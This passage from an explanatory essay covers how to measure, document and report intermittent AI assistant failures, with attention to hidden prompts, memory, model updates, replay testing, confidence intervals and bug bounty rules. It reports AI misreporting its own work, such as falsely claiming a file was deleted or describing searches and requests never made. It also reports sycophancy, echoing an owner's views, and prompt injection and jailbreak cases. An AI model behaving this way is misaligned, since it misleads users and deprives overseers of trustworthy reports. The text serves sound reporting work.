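Outsiders therefore looked for the cause in the text they could see. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) pointed to an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, which xAI had added to Grok's public prompt over the July 4 weekend. That instruction may have contributed, but it is not among the three that xAI identified. A researcher who rebuilt Grok from the published prompt would have tested the wrong configuration.

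Only the operator can reliably restore a hidden system prompt, and only if it has kept each version with the dates and times when it was in use. When the operator and the developer are different companies, the developer's triager may need to ask the operator for the prompt. A user can help by recording the exact time of the failure, so that the operator can look up which prompt was in use.

### Memory, tools and web pages

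Some assistants also bring in information from outside the conversation. Quartz (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI made the default model in ChatGPT in May 2026, could draw on a user's past chats, uploaded files and Gmail account. If a colleague asks the same question from her own account, the model may receive different information, even though the two questions look identical on screen.

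ChatGPT now displays which stored information shaped a reply, so a user can copy it into a report. But a shared conversation link does not include these memory sources, according to Quartz and CIO&Leader's *ChatGPT just replaced GPT-5.3 with GPT-5.5*. A user who reports a failure by sending a link may reasonably think she has sent everything, but the triager receives only part of the input. Users can also delete or correct stored items, and someone who has just received a bad answer has good reason to do so before reporting it.

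The evidence that memory contributes to misbehavior is thin. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that memory had made ChatGPT's excessive agreement with users worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory broadly increased it. A user's memory is therefore worth checking, though these cases don't show how often it matters.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs that a user might harm themselves or someone else. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them in later conversations when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. A triager's test account would have no such notes, and because OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time, the user's account might not have them either by the time anyone reviews the report. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000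 internal evaluations, so they are mostly right but not always. If an inaccurate note led ChatGPT to refuse a harmless request, nothing in the visible conversation would explain why.

Tools can hide a failure more simply. In the spreadsheet case, the deletion might have failed because a colleague had the file open. The employee's test folder had no such conflict, so all ten of his deletions succeeded, and the assistant told the truth each time. He never tested what the assistant says when a deletion fails, which was what the user had complained about. He could easily have done so by locking the file first, but he would have had to know or guess that a deletion had failed. He could have learned that from the record of what the tool returned. Users often cannot see that record, but the company that runs the assistant can log it.

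Live web pages are harder to restore because they change without any action by the company. After xAI released Grok 4, users found that it gave a strange answer when they asked for its surname. According to the company's explanation, quoted by Willison, Grok has no surname, so it searched the web and picked up a viral meme about "MechaHitler". That meme came from the publicity around an earlier failure. Before July 8, the same model with the same prompt could have run the same search and found nothing like it.

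The company also found that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, the model sometimes searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject and tried to match it. The answer could then depend on what Musk had posted that week. xAI changed the prompt in response to both problems. A triager would need the old prompt and a saved copy of the search results to recreate the original replies. A user can save the pages an assistant cites, but only the operator could have recorded all the text the search tool passed to the model.

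### Versions that change under one name

The model itself can change between a failure and its review while the product name stays the same. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company withdrew the update within days:

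| Date in 2025 | What answered under the name GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Before April 24 | The earlier version |
| April 24 to 25 | A mixture, while OpenAI rolled out the update |
| April 25 to 27 | The updated version |
| From late on April 27 | The updated version, with a changed system prompt |
| April 28 to 29 | A mixture, while OpenAI restored the earlier version |
| After the rollback | The earlier version |

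A user who complained about GPT-4o on April 26 was describing a version that was no longer in use by April 30. A triager who selected GPT-4o on April 30 would have tested the version from before the update and could have concluded that the user was exaggerating. Neither would have known from the product name that the model had changed. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it later said that its release notes had contained too little information.

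OpenAI's tests had also missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead. Complaints from ordinary users can therefore be valuable even when they conflict with a developer's measurements. There were many complaints in this case because about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A rarer failure in the same update might have produced only a handful of reports, and nobody could have reproduced it on the public product after the rollback.

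Later that year, two versions of GPT-5 Instant, the default model in ChatGPT, differed even more on one measure. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that, on a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the version released on October 3 followed the company's standards 92 percent of the time and the version released on August 15 did so 27 percent of the time. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the scores do not describe ordinary use, but they do show how much an update can change the answer to the same message.

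Users may not be talking to the model they selected. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* described plans to use its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, for sensitive moments in conversations. By October 2025, OpenAI was rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to ones it considered safer. A user who chose GPT-4o might therefore report a reply from a different model. If the triager then tests GPT-4o and doesn't see the failure, that is only weak evidence about the model that wrote the reply.

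Researchers have argued about what such changes mean since at least 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In one test, they asked both versions whether a series of numbers were prime, and found that accuracy had fallen sharply. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that all of the numbers were prime. The March version had nearly always answered yes and the June version nearly always no, so the test showed a change in behavior but could not show a loss of mathematical ability. This objection is important for claims about capability but matters less for reports of misbehavior, which are about behavior, because both sides accepted that the two versions gave different answers to the same question.

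### Retired models

Developers also remove old models from their products. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that GPT-4o left ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, and the GPT-5.1 models on March 11, but that all of them would remain available through the API. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, companies and universities with Enterprise or Edu subscriptions can still turn on certain older models for a limited period.

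API access lets an outsider keep testing a model after it leaves the product, but it restores only some of the original conditions. The tester has to supply the conversation, system prompt and tools, and does not have ChatGPT's own prompt or its memory of the user. The model's name may also be ambiguous. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so a report that names only "GPT-4o" does not show which version the user had. CIO&Leader reports that the API offers GPT-5.5 as "chat-latest", a name that does not identify a fixed version.

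A model that is removed from ChatGPT may not be available through the API either. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026) reported that o3 would leave ChatGPT on August 26, 2026, but stay in the API for the time being, while GPT-4.5 would leave ChatGPT on June 27 and was already gone from the API. Once a model is gone from both, outsiders have to rely on saved conversations. Only the developer can run the model again, provided it has kept the weights and is willing to load them for one report.

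### What a clean test of the latest version shows

Some reporting programs accept only failures that occur in the latest version of a model. Testing that version is a reasonable way to check whether the developer still has something to fix, but it can't establish whether the user's report was true.

Suppose the assistant misled users about failed deletions in half of all attempts, and then an update removed the problem. If the triager had tested the old version under the right conditions, ten clean results would have been strong evidence against the user's report. On the new version, he would get ten clean results whether she was right or had invented the story, so they should not change his opinion of her report.

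An update can make a failure much rarer without removing it, as the two GPT-5 versions show. If a triager picked ten conversations at random from OpenAI's mental health test, the chance that all ten replies would meet the company's standards is about 2 in a million for the August version and 43 percent for the October version. A user who complained in September could have been describing a failure that happened in most of these conversations. A triager who reviewed her complaint in late October might easily see no failures, but would be wrong to conclude that she was mistaken.

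Ordinary software has the same problem. Joorabchi and colleagues found that the most common reason a bug report could not be reproduced was an earlier repair. But a developer could usually find that repair in the code's history and link the report to it. A new model version changes a very large number of weights at once, and nobody can point to the ones that stopped the assistant from misreporting deletions. Unless the developer runs the old version again, it may not know whether the update fixed the failure, made it rarer, or did not affect it.

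The latest version may also pass a test because the conditions around the model changed, even though the flaw remains. On the night of April 27, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the sycophancy, but the updated weights stayed in service until the rollback. A triager testing the model that night would have seen better behavior from the same weights, but a company using them with its own prompt could still have had the original problem.

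## How to measure and document a failure that happens only sometimes

The user whose spreadsheet stayed in the folder can measure how often the failure happens. She can also save a record of it before the company edits its system prompt or the triager tests a different version, since she controls neither.

### Save the record before testing anything

She should first copy the whole conversation into a file of her own, because the screenshot she sent leaves out the earlier messages. A transcript records only what the assistant wrote, so she also needs proof that the reply was false, which the folder's history provides.

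Next, she should write down the conditions, starting with the exact time and time zone. Some of the other conditions appear on her screen. Only the operator, or a programmer who chooses the settings himself through the API, can find out the rest.

| What to save | Can an ordinary chat user get it? | Can an API user or operator get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Yes, by copying it | Yes |
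| Proof of what happened outside the chat | Usually | Usually |
| Time and time zone | Yes | Yes |
| Product, app and displayed model name | Yes | Yes |
| Exact model version | Often not | Yes, if the name refers to a fixed version |
| Temperature and similar settings | Rarely | Yes, where the API exposes them |
| System prompt | Usually not | Yes |
| Memory and uploaded files | Partly | Yes |
| Tool calls and their results | Only what the app displays | Yes, with logging on |
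| Conversation or request ID | In some products | Yes |

The ID is a code that helps the company's staff find their own record of the exchange, which may include the tool results and system prompt that the user could not see. In Microsoft's Copilot, anyone can get one by typing "/id" into the chat, and Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* asks for it in every report. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in assistant, and its *Getting a Request ID* tells users to get one by running the "Report AI Action" command. Cursor warns that IDs are "highly limited" in its private mode, which business accounts have on by default, and recommends turning the mode off when reporting an issue. An employee who turns it off only after a failure may have to make the failure happen again to get a usable ID.

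OpenAI includes a request ID in the x-request-id header of each API response and recommends logging it. Another header, openai-version, is easy to misread because it gives the version of the API, not the model that replied.

ChatGPT users can report a conversation from the message itself or through a web form, according to OpenAI. When people contact its support staff, OpenAI asks for their browser, operating system and device, a link to any custom version of ChatGPT they were using, and the exact text of any safety warning.

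OpenAI tells people to leave personal data out of the screenshots and recordings they send. The user in the example was working with customer addresses, so she will have to redact them from the copy she sends. She should also keep the original, because the failure may not appear when the model is given the redacted text.

A reporter who doesn't know a detail should write "unknown". Security researchers who tried early versions of Longpre and colleagues' form asked for that option. A guess at the model version could send the triager to the wrong model, but a triager who sees "unknown" will know to look it up.

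### Repeat the test and count the failures

Suppose a colleague mentions that she had the spreadsheet open that afternoon, which may have blocked the deletion. The user can now set up a better test than the employee's by creating a dummy spreadsheet, opening it on a second computer so that it can't be deleted, and asking the assistant in a new session to delete it. She then repeats the test in another new session.

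The earlier formula for ten clean attempts can also be used to calculate how many sessions she needs. With a failure rate of *p*, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 95 percent and solving for *n* gives the last column below.

| Failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 10 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of one |
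|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2,995 |

At two minutes per attempt, 29 attempts take about an hour and 2,995 take about 100 hours. Someone working by hand in a chat window can therefore look for failures that happen at least a few percent of the time. Rarer failures require software that runs the attempts, or a way to start each attempt closer to the point where the failure occurs.

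A tester who sees no failures can still estimate an upper limit on how common the failure is. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gave surgeons a simple rule for complications they had not yet seen. After zero events in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval is about 3/*n* when *n* is above 30. This limit is the failure rate at which *n* clean results would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring. Forty clean sessions give an upper limit of about 7.5 percent, and 300 give about 1 percent.

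The employee ran only ten sessions, which is too few for the shortcut, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 26 percent. He could accurately have written that the assistant probably misreports fewer than about a quarter of deletions in short sessions where nothing blocks the file. Readers would then have seen how little he had tested.

The upper limit is easy to mistake for an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance recommends using the same rule to estimate how common a side effect is when it appeared only after the drug went on sale. This can make the side effect look more common than it is. Similarly, forty sessions without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 7 percent, but also with a rate of zero.

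A count of zero failures also depends on how thoroughly the tester checked. When a treatment is reported to have caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the methods of detection were, as well as how many patients took part. A tester who reads the assistant's replies but never opens the folder will not find a false confirmation, however many sessions they run.

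### Put an interval around the rate

Suppose the user runs 40 sessions with the blocked file, and the assistant falsely claims to have deleted it in 6 of them. She estimates a failure rate of 15 percent, but another 40 sessions could easily produce 3 failures or 10. A confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimate from such a small sample is. If many testers repeated the experiment and each calculated a 95 percent interval, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true rate.

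The formula that most textbooks teach, the Wald interval, works badly with small counts. For 1 failure in 40 attempts, it gives a range of −2 to 7 percent, and for zero failures it gives a range of exactly zero to zero, as if the tester had proved that the failure never happens. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that its problems were more persistent than people had appreciated. For small samples, they recommend either the Wilson interval or another method, the Jeffreys interval. With *k* failures in *n* attempts, the Wilson interval is:

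(*k* + *z*²/2) / (*n* + *z*²) ± [*z* / (*n* + *z*²)] × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4)

For 95 percent confidence, *z* is 1.96. With 6 failures in 40 attempts, the formula gives 18 percent plus or minus 11 points, or about 7 to 29 percent. The midpoint is above the observed rate of 15 percent because the formula pulls estimates from small samples toward one half.

This range is wide, but it may be narrow enough for a report. Even at the lower end, the assistant would misreport about one blocked deletion in fourteen, and a developer would probably want to know that. If the user had made ten times as many attempts and found 60 failures in 400, the estimate would still be 15 percent, and the interval would be only about three times narrower, from 12 to 19 percent.

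The interval accounts only for chance and assumes that every attempt had the same failure rate, but a company can change the system prompt or model between attempts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found in ChatGPT traffic that the rate of a typical misbehavior varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. Changes to system prompts may explain part of this variation. The user should therefore record the date of every attempt and spread the attempts over several days. Spreading them out also makes it less likely that they all reach the same faulty server.

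### Leave the first failure out of the count

The false reply that prompted the user's tests does not belong in her count. She would not have run them if the assistant had told the truth, so that reply was certain to be a failure whatever the true rate was. Including it would introduce selection bias.

Users who honestly report everything they saw can still overstate a failure rate tenfold if they count the failure that prompted them to test. Suppose 10,000 users each ask for a deletion once, and the assistant misreports 1 percent of them. About 100 users see a false reply, and each of them runs ten more tests. Those 1,000 tests produce about ten more failures, which correctly gives a rate of 1 percent. If each user also counts the original failure, the total becomes about 110 failures in 1,100 attempts, or 10 percent.

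Drug safety has the same problem because doctors and patients report the side effects they notice but seldom report when there are none. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the guidance explicitly advises against using such reports to assign frequencies to side effects. The original failure still belongs in the user's report as an incident.

Stopping as soon as a failure appears can also distort the measured rate. Suppose the true failure rate is 10 percent, and many testers each try until they see one failure, then estimate the rate as one divided by their number of attempts. Their estimates average 26 percent. One tester in ten sees a failure on the first attempt and reports a rate of 100 percent, which pulls the average up. The user can avoid this by choosing the number of attempts in advance and finishing them all.

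She should also log every attempt, with its time, its ID if she can get one, the assistant's full reply and the state of the folder afterward. At the DEF CON event, the software kept this log for the participants. Without a complete log, a reader who sees 6 failures in 40 attempts can't rule out that there were really 400 attempts and most of the clean ones are missing.

Users also need a rule for counting attempts that end in an error message or a refusal. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of when harmful text in a prompt leads a model to misbehave more broadly, counted replies blocked by a filter as harmless and kept them in the total. Dropping them would have left a smaller total for conditions that triggered the filter more often, and the rates would no longer have been comparable. In the spreadsheet test, a session that crashes before the assistant answers would likewise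 count as one of the forty, and the user should report how many sessions crashed.

A user may try several wordings of a request to find one that triggers the failure. If she tries ten versions four times each and picks one that fails three times out of four, chance probably contributed to that result. She should run that version again, perhaps forty times, and report only the new results as its failure rate.

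### Replay the conversation from just before the failure

Running new sessions is an inefficient way to study a failure that depends on conditions few sessions reach. The user's session was long, the deletion had failed, and the conversation may have contained an earlier false confirmation about an invoice. If one session in 200 reaches a state like this, and the assistant then misreports the deletion 40 percent of the time, each new session has a 0.2 percent chance of producing such a failure.

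Twenty new sessions would then have about a 4 percent chance of showing the failure at least once, and the user would need 1,497 for a 95 percent chance. Prefix replay avoids this search. The tester loads the saved conversation up to the point just before the false reply and has the model write the next reply. She records the result, removes the new reply from the conversation and samples again from the same point. Twenty replays would have a 99.996 percent chance of showing the failure at least once, and six would be enough for a 95 percent chance.

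| | New session | Replay of the saved conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure in each attempt | 0.2% | 40% |
| Chance of at least one failure in 20 attempts | 4% | 99.996% |
| Attempts needed for a 95% chance of one | 1,497 | 6 |

Replaying a conversation through the API requires a saved transcript and a model that the API still offers. If the user has no API access, she can send the transcript to the triager and ask him to replay it. Some chat apps let people regenerate the last reply, which is a rough version of the same method. She should copy the original reply before regenerating it, and check whether the assistant uses its tools again with each new reply.

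Where she cuts the conversation affects what she tests. If the saved text ends with her request to delete the file, the assistant has to try the deletion again and may succeed because nobody has the file open now. If the text also includes the assistant's attempt and the error message, every replay begins after a failed deletion. The second cut is better for testing whether the assistant reports failures truthfully, but it requires the tool's output, which an ordinary user may not have.

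Before a new model's release, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used prefix replay to predict how often it would misbehave. They took conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Their predictions were usually within a factor of two to five of the rates they later measured in real use. In preliminary tests, generating several further turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates, so sampling one reply may be enough for many failures.

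Replays can greatly underestimate how often a failure happens, as in Williams and colleagues' largest error for GPT-5.4. Some models used their browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if they had searched the web. Replays predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times in 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The main cause appears to have been a difference between the software that ran the replays and the software that served ChatGPT. After separating the sources of error, Williams and colleagues estimated that with a perfect copy of the real environment, every prediction would have been within a factor of about 2.5 of the real rate.

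An outsider's copy of the environment is usually worse than OpenAI's, because she lacks the hidden system prompt and perhaps the tools. If she replays the saved conversation and the failure recurs, that is good evidence that the conversation can trigger it. A replay without the failure could just mean that her copy was missing something.

Tools are the hardest part to restore. In a separate test on coding work, Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' outputs. They then showed another model one real and one simulated run and asked it which was real. When the simulator had little information, the judging model picked the simulated run 11.6 percent of the time. That rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would give, when the simulator could consult the original conversation, the code as it was that day, a database of past tool results and read-only copies of network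 services. The original conversation helped partly because it recorded the tool failures. According to Williams and colleagues, unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior, so a replay in which every tool works may remove the cause.

### What a replay leaves open

Replay measures the elicitation probability of one saved conversation. It does not show how often other users reach a similar state. The same 40 percent failure rate in replay would mean 2,000 false confirmations per million sessions if one session in 200 reaches such a state, but only 20 if one in 20,000 does.

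According to ExecutiveGov, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, draws a similar distinction between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy on the wider population of questions like them. Replaying one conversation more times makes the estimate for that conversation more precise but adds no information about others. The replayed conversation is also unlikely to be typical, because the user chose it for having failed.

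The user could replay several saved conversations, but she should not pool the results as if every replay were independent. Suppose three conversations, replayed 20 times each, produce 18 failures, 1 failure and none. The pooled rate is 32 percent, with an apparent interval of 21 to 44 percent, but none of the conversations failed at close to that rate. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* averaged the repeated replies to each question before analyzing them, so that extra samples would not give one question more weight. The user should likewise report the three results separately and say that they come from three conversations, not sixty.

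Only the operator can count how many real sessions reach the risky state. The closest substitute available to outsiders is WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with each of three newer models. The resulting estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, while estimates from recent private data were off by a factor of 1.75. OpenAI reports that the predictions were worst where current use has moved furthest from WildChat, especially for technical work and agents. WildChat is therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant that manages files runs into a blocked deletion.

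The user can say that she does not know how common the state is and still describe it precisely enough for the company to search its logs. For example, she could describe it as sessions in which the deletion tool returned an error and the next reply contained the word "deleted".

### Remove one condition at a time

Once replay produces the failure regularly, a tester can look for its cause by changing one thing in the saved conversation and replaying it again. This is the same ablation that xAI used on Grok's instructions. Suppose a colleague with API access runs 40 replays of each version and gets these invented results:

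| Change to the saved conversation | False confirmations in 40 replays | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 16 (40%) | 26% to 55% |
| Removed the user's request for short answers | 15 (38%) | 24% to 53% |
| Removed the earlier false confirmation | 8 (20%) | 10% to 35% |
| Made the tool's vague error message say "file not deleted" | 3 (8%) | 3% to 20% |

The request for short answers seems to make little difference. Rewriting the error message makes a large difference, and the developer can do that without retraining the model. The effect of the earlier false confirmation is less certain. If that message had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the drop from 16 to 8 about 7 percent of the time. The tester should run more replays of those two versions before claiming that the message matters.

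Trying many conditions, like trying many wordings, raises the risk of a false alarm. If a tester tries ten changes that have no effect, and each has a 5 percent chance of appearing to have one, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 percent. The tester should therefore rerun the most promising change before reporting it.

Changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause. If a vague error message and an earlier false confirmation were each enough to produce the failure, removing only one would leave the rate unchanged, and the tester might wrongly dismiss both. When no single change has an effect, the tester should try removing conditions in pairs.

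Ablation can shorten a conversation enough for a triager to read it in a few minutes. If the short version fails as often as the long one, it should go at the top of the report. The user should also attach the full conversation, because shortening can hide a failure.

### Decide in advance what counts as a failure

All of these counts depend on which replies the tester calls false. She should write the rule for this before the first attempt, because choosing it after reading the replies would let her choose the result, perhaps without noticing. For the spreadsheet, the rule could read, "The reply states or clearly implies that the file is gone, and the file is still in the folder five minutes later." She also has to decide whether to count ambiguous replies, such as "I've asked for the file to be removed" or "That should be taken care of." If 6 of 40 replies plainly claim a deletion and 4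 more are ambiguous, the failure rate is 15 percent without the ambiguous replies and 25 percent with them.

If the rule proves unworkable, she can change it, as long as she applies the new version to every reply and reports the change. Williams and colleagues set the instructions for their automated grader before release and used the same instructions on real traffic afterward. If the instructions had changed, a difference between the predicted and actual rates might have come from the grader.

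The rule should rest on things other people can check, such as the text of the reply and the contents of the folder. "The assistant tried to deceive me" can't be checked this way, because it requires a judgment about what went on inside the model. OpenAI's graders could read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which outsiders usually cannot see in full. Without that access, the average error in Williams and colleagues' WildChat estimates for such behavior was 3.1-fold rather than 2.5-fold, a difference that could be due to chance.

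A second person should label at least some of the replies without knowing which condition each came from. For larger tests, people often have another model do the labeling, and they then need to check it for mistakes. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, the judge model's labels agreed well with human labels on a sample of 320 replies. It caught 85 percent of the bad replies and passed 98.9 percent of the good ones.

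Even a judge this accurate can give misleading results when failures are rare. Among 10,000 replies with a true failure rate of 1 percent, it would correctly flag 85 and wrongly flag about 109. The measured rate would be almost double the true one, and more than half of the flagged replies would be fine. A person should therefore read every flagged reply before reporting it as a failure.

### Write a claim that matches the test

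According to ExecutiveGov, draft guidance from CAISI, the US government's center for testing advanced AI models, recommends that evaluators give confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what they tested. "The assistant lies about its work" goes well beyond forty sessions with a blocked spreadsheet. The user could write this instead:

> On September 14, 2026, at 3:20 p.m. Eastern time, the assistant told me it had deleted a spreadsheet of customer addresses. The file was still in the folder the next morning. I attach the full transcript, conversation ID and folder history. From September 16 to 18, I tested how the assistant reports a failed deletion by running 40 new sessions in the web app with its default model. In each session, I asked it to delete a dummy spreadsheet that I had opened on a second computer to block deletion. It should have told me that the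 file was still there. In 6 sessions (15 percent, 95 percent interval 7 to 29 percent), it said or clearly implied that the file was gone. This count excludes the original conversation. I chose the number of sessions and the definition of a failure beforehand, and I attach a log of all 40 sessions. I do not know the model version, the system prompt or how often deletions fail for other users. People who believe such a reply may leave personal data where others can open it.

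The claim includes what the assistant should have done because a triager may otherwise disagree that the reply was wrong. Researchers who advised Longpre and colleagues suggested that reporting forms include a field for the expected behavior alongside the observed one. The harm gets its own sentence because a failure rate does not measure severity. The same researchers pointed out that a problem can look minor for one person but be severe across many, so the user should describe what happened to her and leave the company to estimate the total harm, since it knows how many people delete files.

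If her colleague also replayed the original conversation, those results belong in a separate sentence with their own conditions, such as "16 of 40 replays through the API, without the app's system prompt". Adding them to the 6 in 40 would give 22 failures in 80, which isn't the failure rate under either set of conditions.

If the failure doesn't appear in any of the forty new sessions, she should still file the report. She would write "0 of 40, so probably below 7.5 percent under these conditions" and attach the same transcript, ID and folder history. The company can then look up the original session, where the tool's error message may explain why her test didn't reproduce the failure.

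## What reporting programs require, and why

The user with the spreadsheet has a careful report, but it doesn't clearly fit the large bug bounty programs. Most require reporters to show that other people can reproduce the problem, and they usually exclude misbehavior that no attacker caused. The rules are designed for reports of something an attacker could do to somebody else.

### The 50 percent rule

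On March 25, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities. One category covers third-party prompt injection and data exfiltration, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that someone else's agent will read, such as a web page. The planted text might make the agent send its user's private files to the attacker. OpenAI requires this behavior to be reproducible at least 50 percent of the time.

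OpenAI applies the 50 percent figure only to that category. Its other categories include agents that perform disallowed actions on OpenAI's website at scale, leaks of proprietary information, and ways to evade account suspensions. For any other potentially harmful action by one of its agents, the company asks for "plausible and material harm" but gives no number. The program's general rules do require issues to be "consistently reproducible", according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* uses the same phrase for the high-severity reports that can earn the top reward of $7,500. Someone who reports a different kind of harm therefore doesn't know what failure rate would count as consistently reproducible.

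OpenAI's announcement still had this wording in June 2026. In September, the company disclosed six more incidents of concerning model behavior and updated its framework for reporting misalignment (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*). But *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a process for reporting safety issues internally, which would not help an outside user. In November, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a higher maximum payout for exceptional critical findings.

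It makes sense to measure how reliable an attack is, because the attacker chooses the text and the targets and repeats whatever works, so a more reliable attack is more useful. But 50 percent is a high bar even for attacks. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026), a practitioner's guide to running such a program, argues that a naive 50 percent rule excludes most of the real findings in a probabilistic system, and gives the example of an injection that succeeds 8 percent of the time. An attacker could write that injection once and, if 1,000 agents read it, hijack about 80 of them.

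Reliability is a poor measure of harm that a model does unprompted. The harm from false deletion claims depends on how often the assistant makes them, how many people ask for deletions, and what they lose by believing the reply. If the assistant misreports one deletion in 1,000 and users ask for ten million deletions, it will mislead about 10,000 people. An exploit that works 60 percent of the time but reaches 100 people will harm about 60. A rule requiring 50 percent reliability would accept a report of the exploit but not of the false deletion claims.

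### Steps that a reviewer can follow

Other programs require a problem to be reproducible without specifying how often it must recur. Microsoft's Copilot program, last revised on October 20, 2026, accepts only vulnerabilities that can be reproduced on the latest, fully patched version of the product. This rule tests whether Microsoft still has something to fix, so a true report can fail it.

The conversation ID that Microsoft requests lets its staff find the original exchange. A Microsoft 365 Copilot program that ran from February 17 to March 18, 2026 also required researchers to press the "thumbs down" button under the reply, enter the ID there, and describe in their report how they expected the system to behave. This information is useful even when a failure never recurs, since staff can compare what the model wrote with what it should have written.

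Anthropic's security program does not pay for reports that lack the detail needed to reproduce the issue. Its policy of May 7, 2026 also requires a working proof of concept (a demonstration that the attack succeeds). xAI requires a vulnerability to be "verifiable and reproducible" and refuses reports whose only proof is a video, though the file with these rules carried an expiry date of June 7, 2026. Google's AI program requires reporters to verify their findings before submitting them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

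All of these rules test whether someone else can follow the reporter's steps and get the same result. In ordinary software, a failed attempt to reproduce a problem often means that the reporter left something out. With the spreadsheet, even if the instructions were complete, a reviewer who followed them once would get a truthful answer 85 percent of the time and could easily blame the report for a result that came from chance.

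### Misbehavior without an attacker

Reporting programs exclude many reports of model misbehavior because of their subject, before considering whether the behavior can be reproduced. OpenAI explains in its security bounty rules that model safety issues fit the program badly because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Solving them often takes substantial research. OpenAI directs these reports to a feedback form and says its researchers can use them to improve the model.

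OpenAI also excludes cases in which someone gets the model to pretend to do bad things or to be a computer running code. Microsoft similarly excludes hallucinations in which the model pretends to run code the user gave it. These exclusions probably exist because people mistake an invented computer session for a real break-in. But a triager could easily apply them to an agent that falsely claims, without any prompting, to have used a tool. In a transcript, the excluded cases look very similar to what the Codex user complained about, which was an agent describing a network request it had never inspected.

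Google has narrowed what it accepts from outsiders. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* listed prompt attacks among the discoveries that Google's abuse program accepted, but not jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). The dedicated AI program Google announced in October 2025 excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. It still covers attacks that change a victim's account or data. Google says its reward program is for security vulnerabilities and abuse issues, and that people should report problems with content through the product itself, with details of the model and context.

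A reporting button inside a product can, in principle, attach the model version and settings that the user cannot see. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google said it would look for ways to collect such details while protecting users' privacy.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, which it defines as a technique that reliably gets a model to break its rules across a wide range of prompts. The jailbreak has to get past filters called Constitutional Classifiers and draw out detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. A reliable jailbreak is more dangerous because someone trying to build a weapon would need many correct answers. Anthropic gives accepted participants free access to a setup that matches its latest live model and filters, which removes one common reason that reproductions fail.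 In exchange, participants sign a confidentiality agreement and need permission to publish any jailbreak they find, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

Meta and Mozilla also focus on attackers. Meta accepts reports about its language models only if they demonstrate a privacy or security problem, such as a way to extract training data. Mozilla's 0DIN program pays for flaws in models from many companies, and its *Program Scope* lists rewards from $100 for extracting a system prompt to $15,000 for extracting a model's weights. For flaws in applications, 0DIN asks whether an attacker can make the application read, write or execute something without authorization. An assistant that misreports its own work to its user doesn't fit any of these categories.

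If the spreadsheet user followed each company's published rules, her report would go to these places:

| Program owner | Where her report would go | Is a bounty available? |
|---|---|---|
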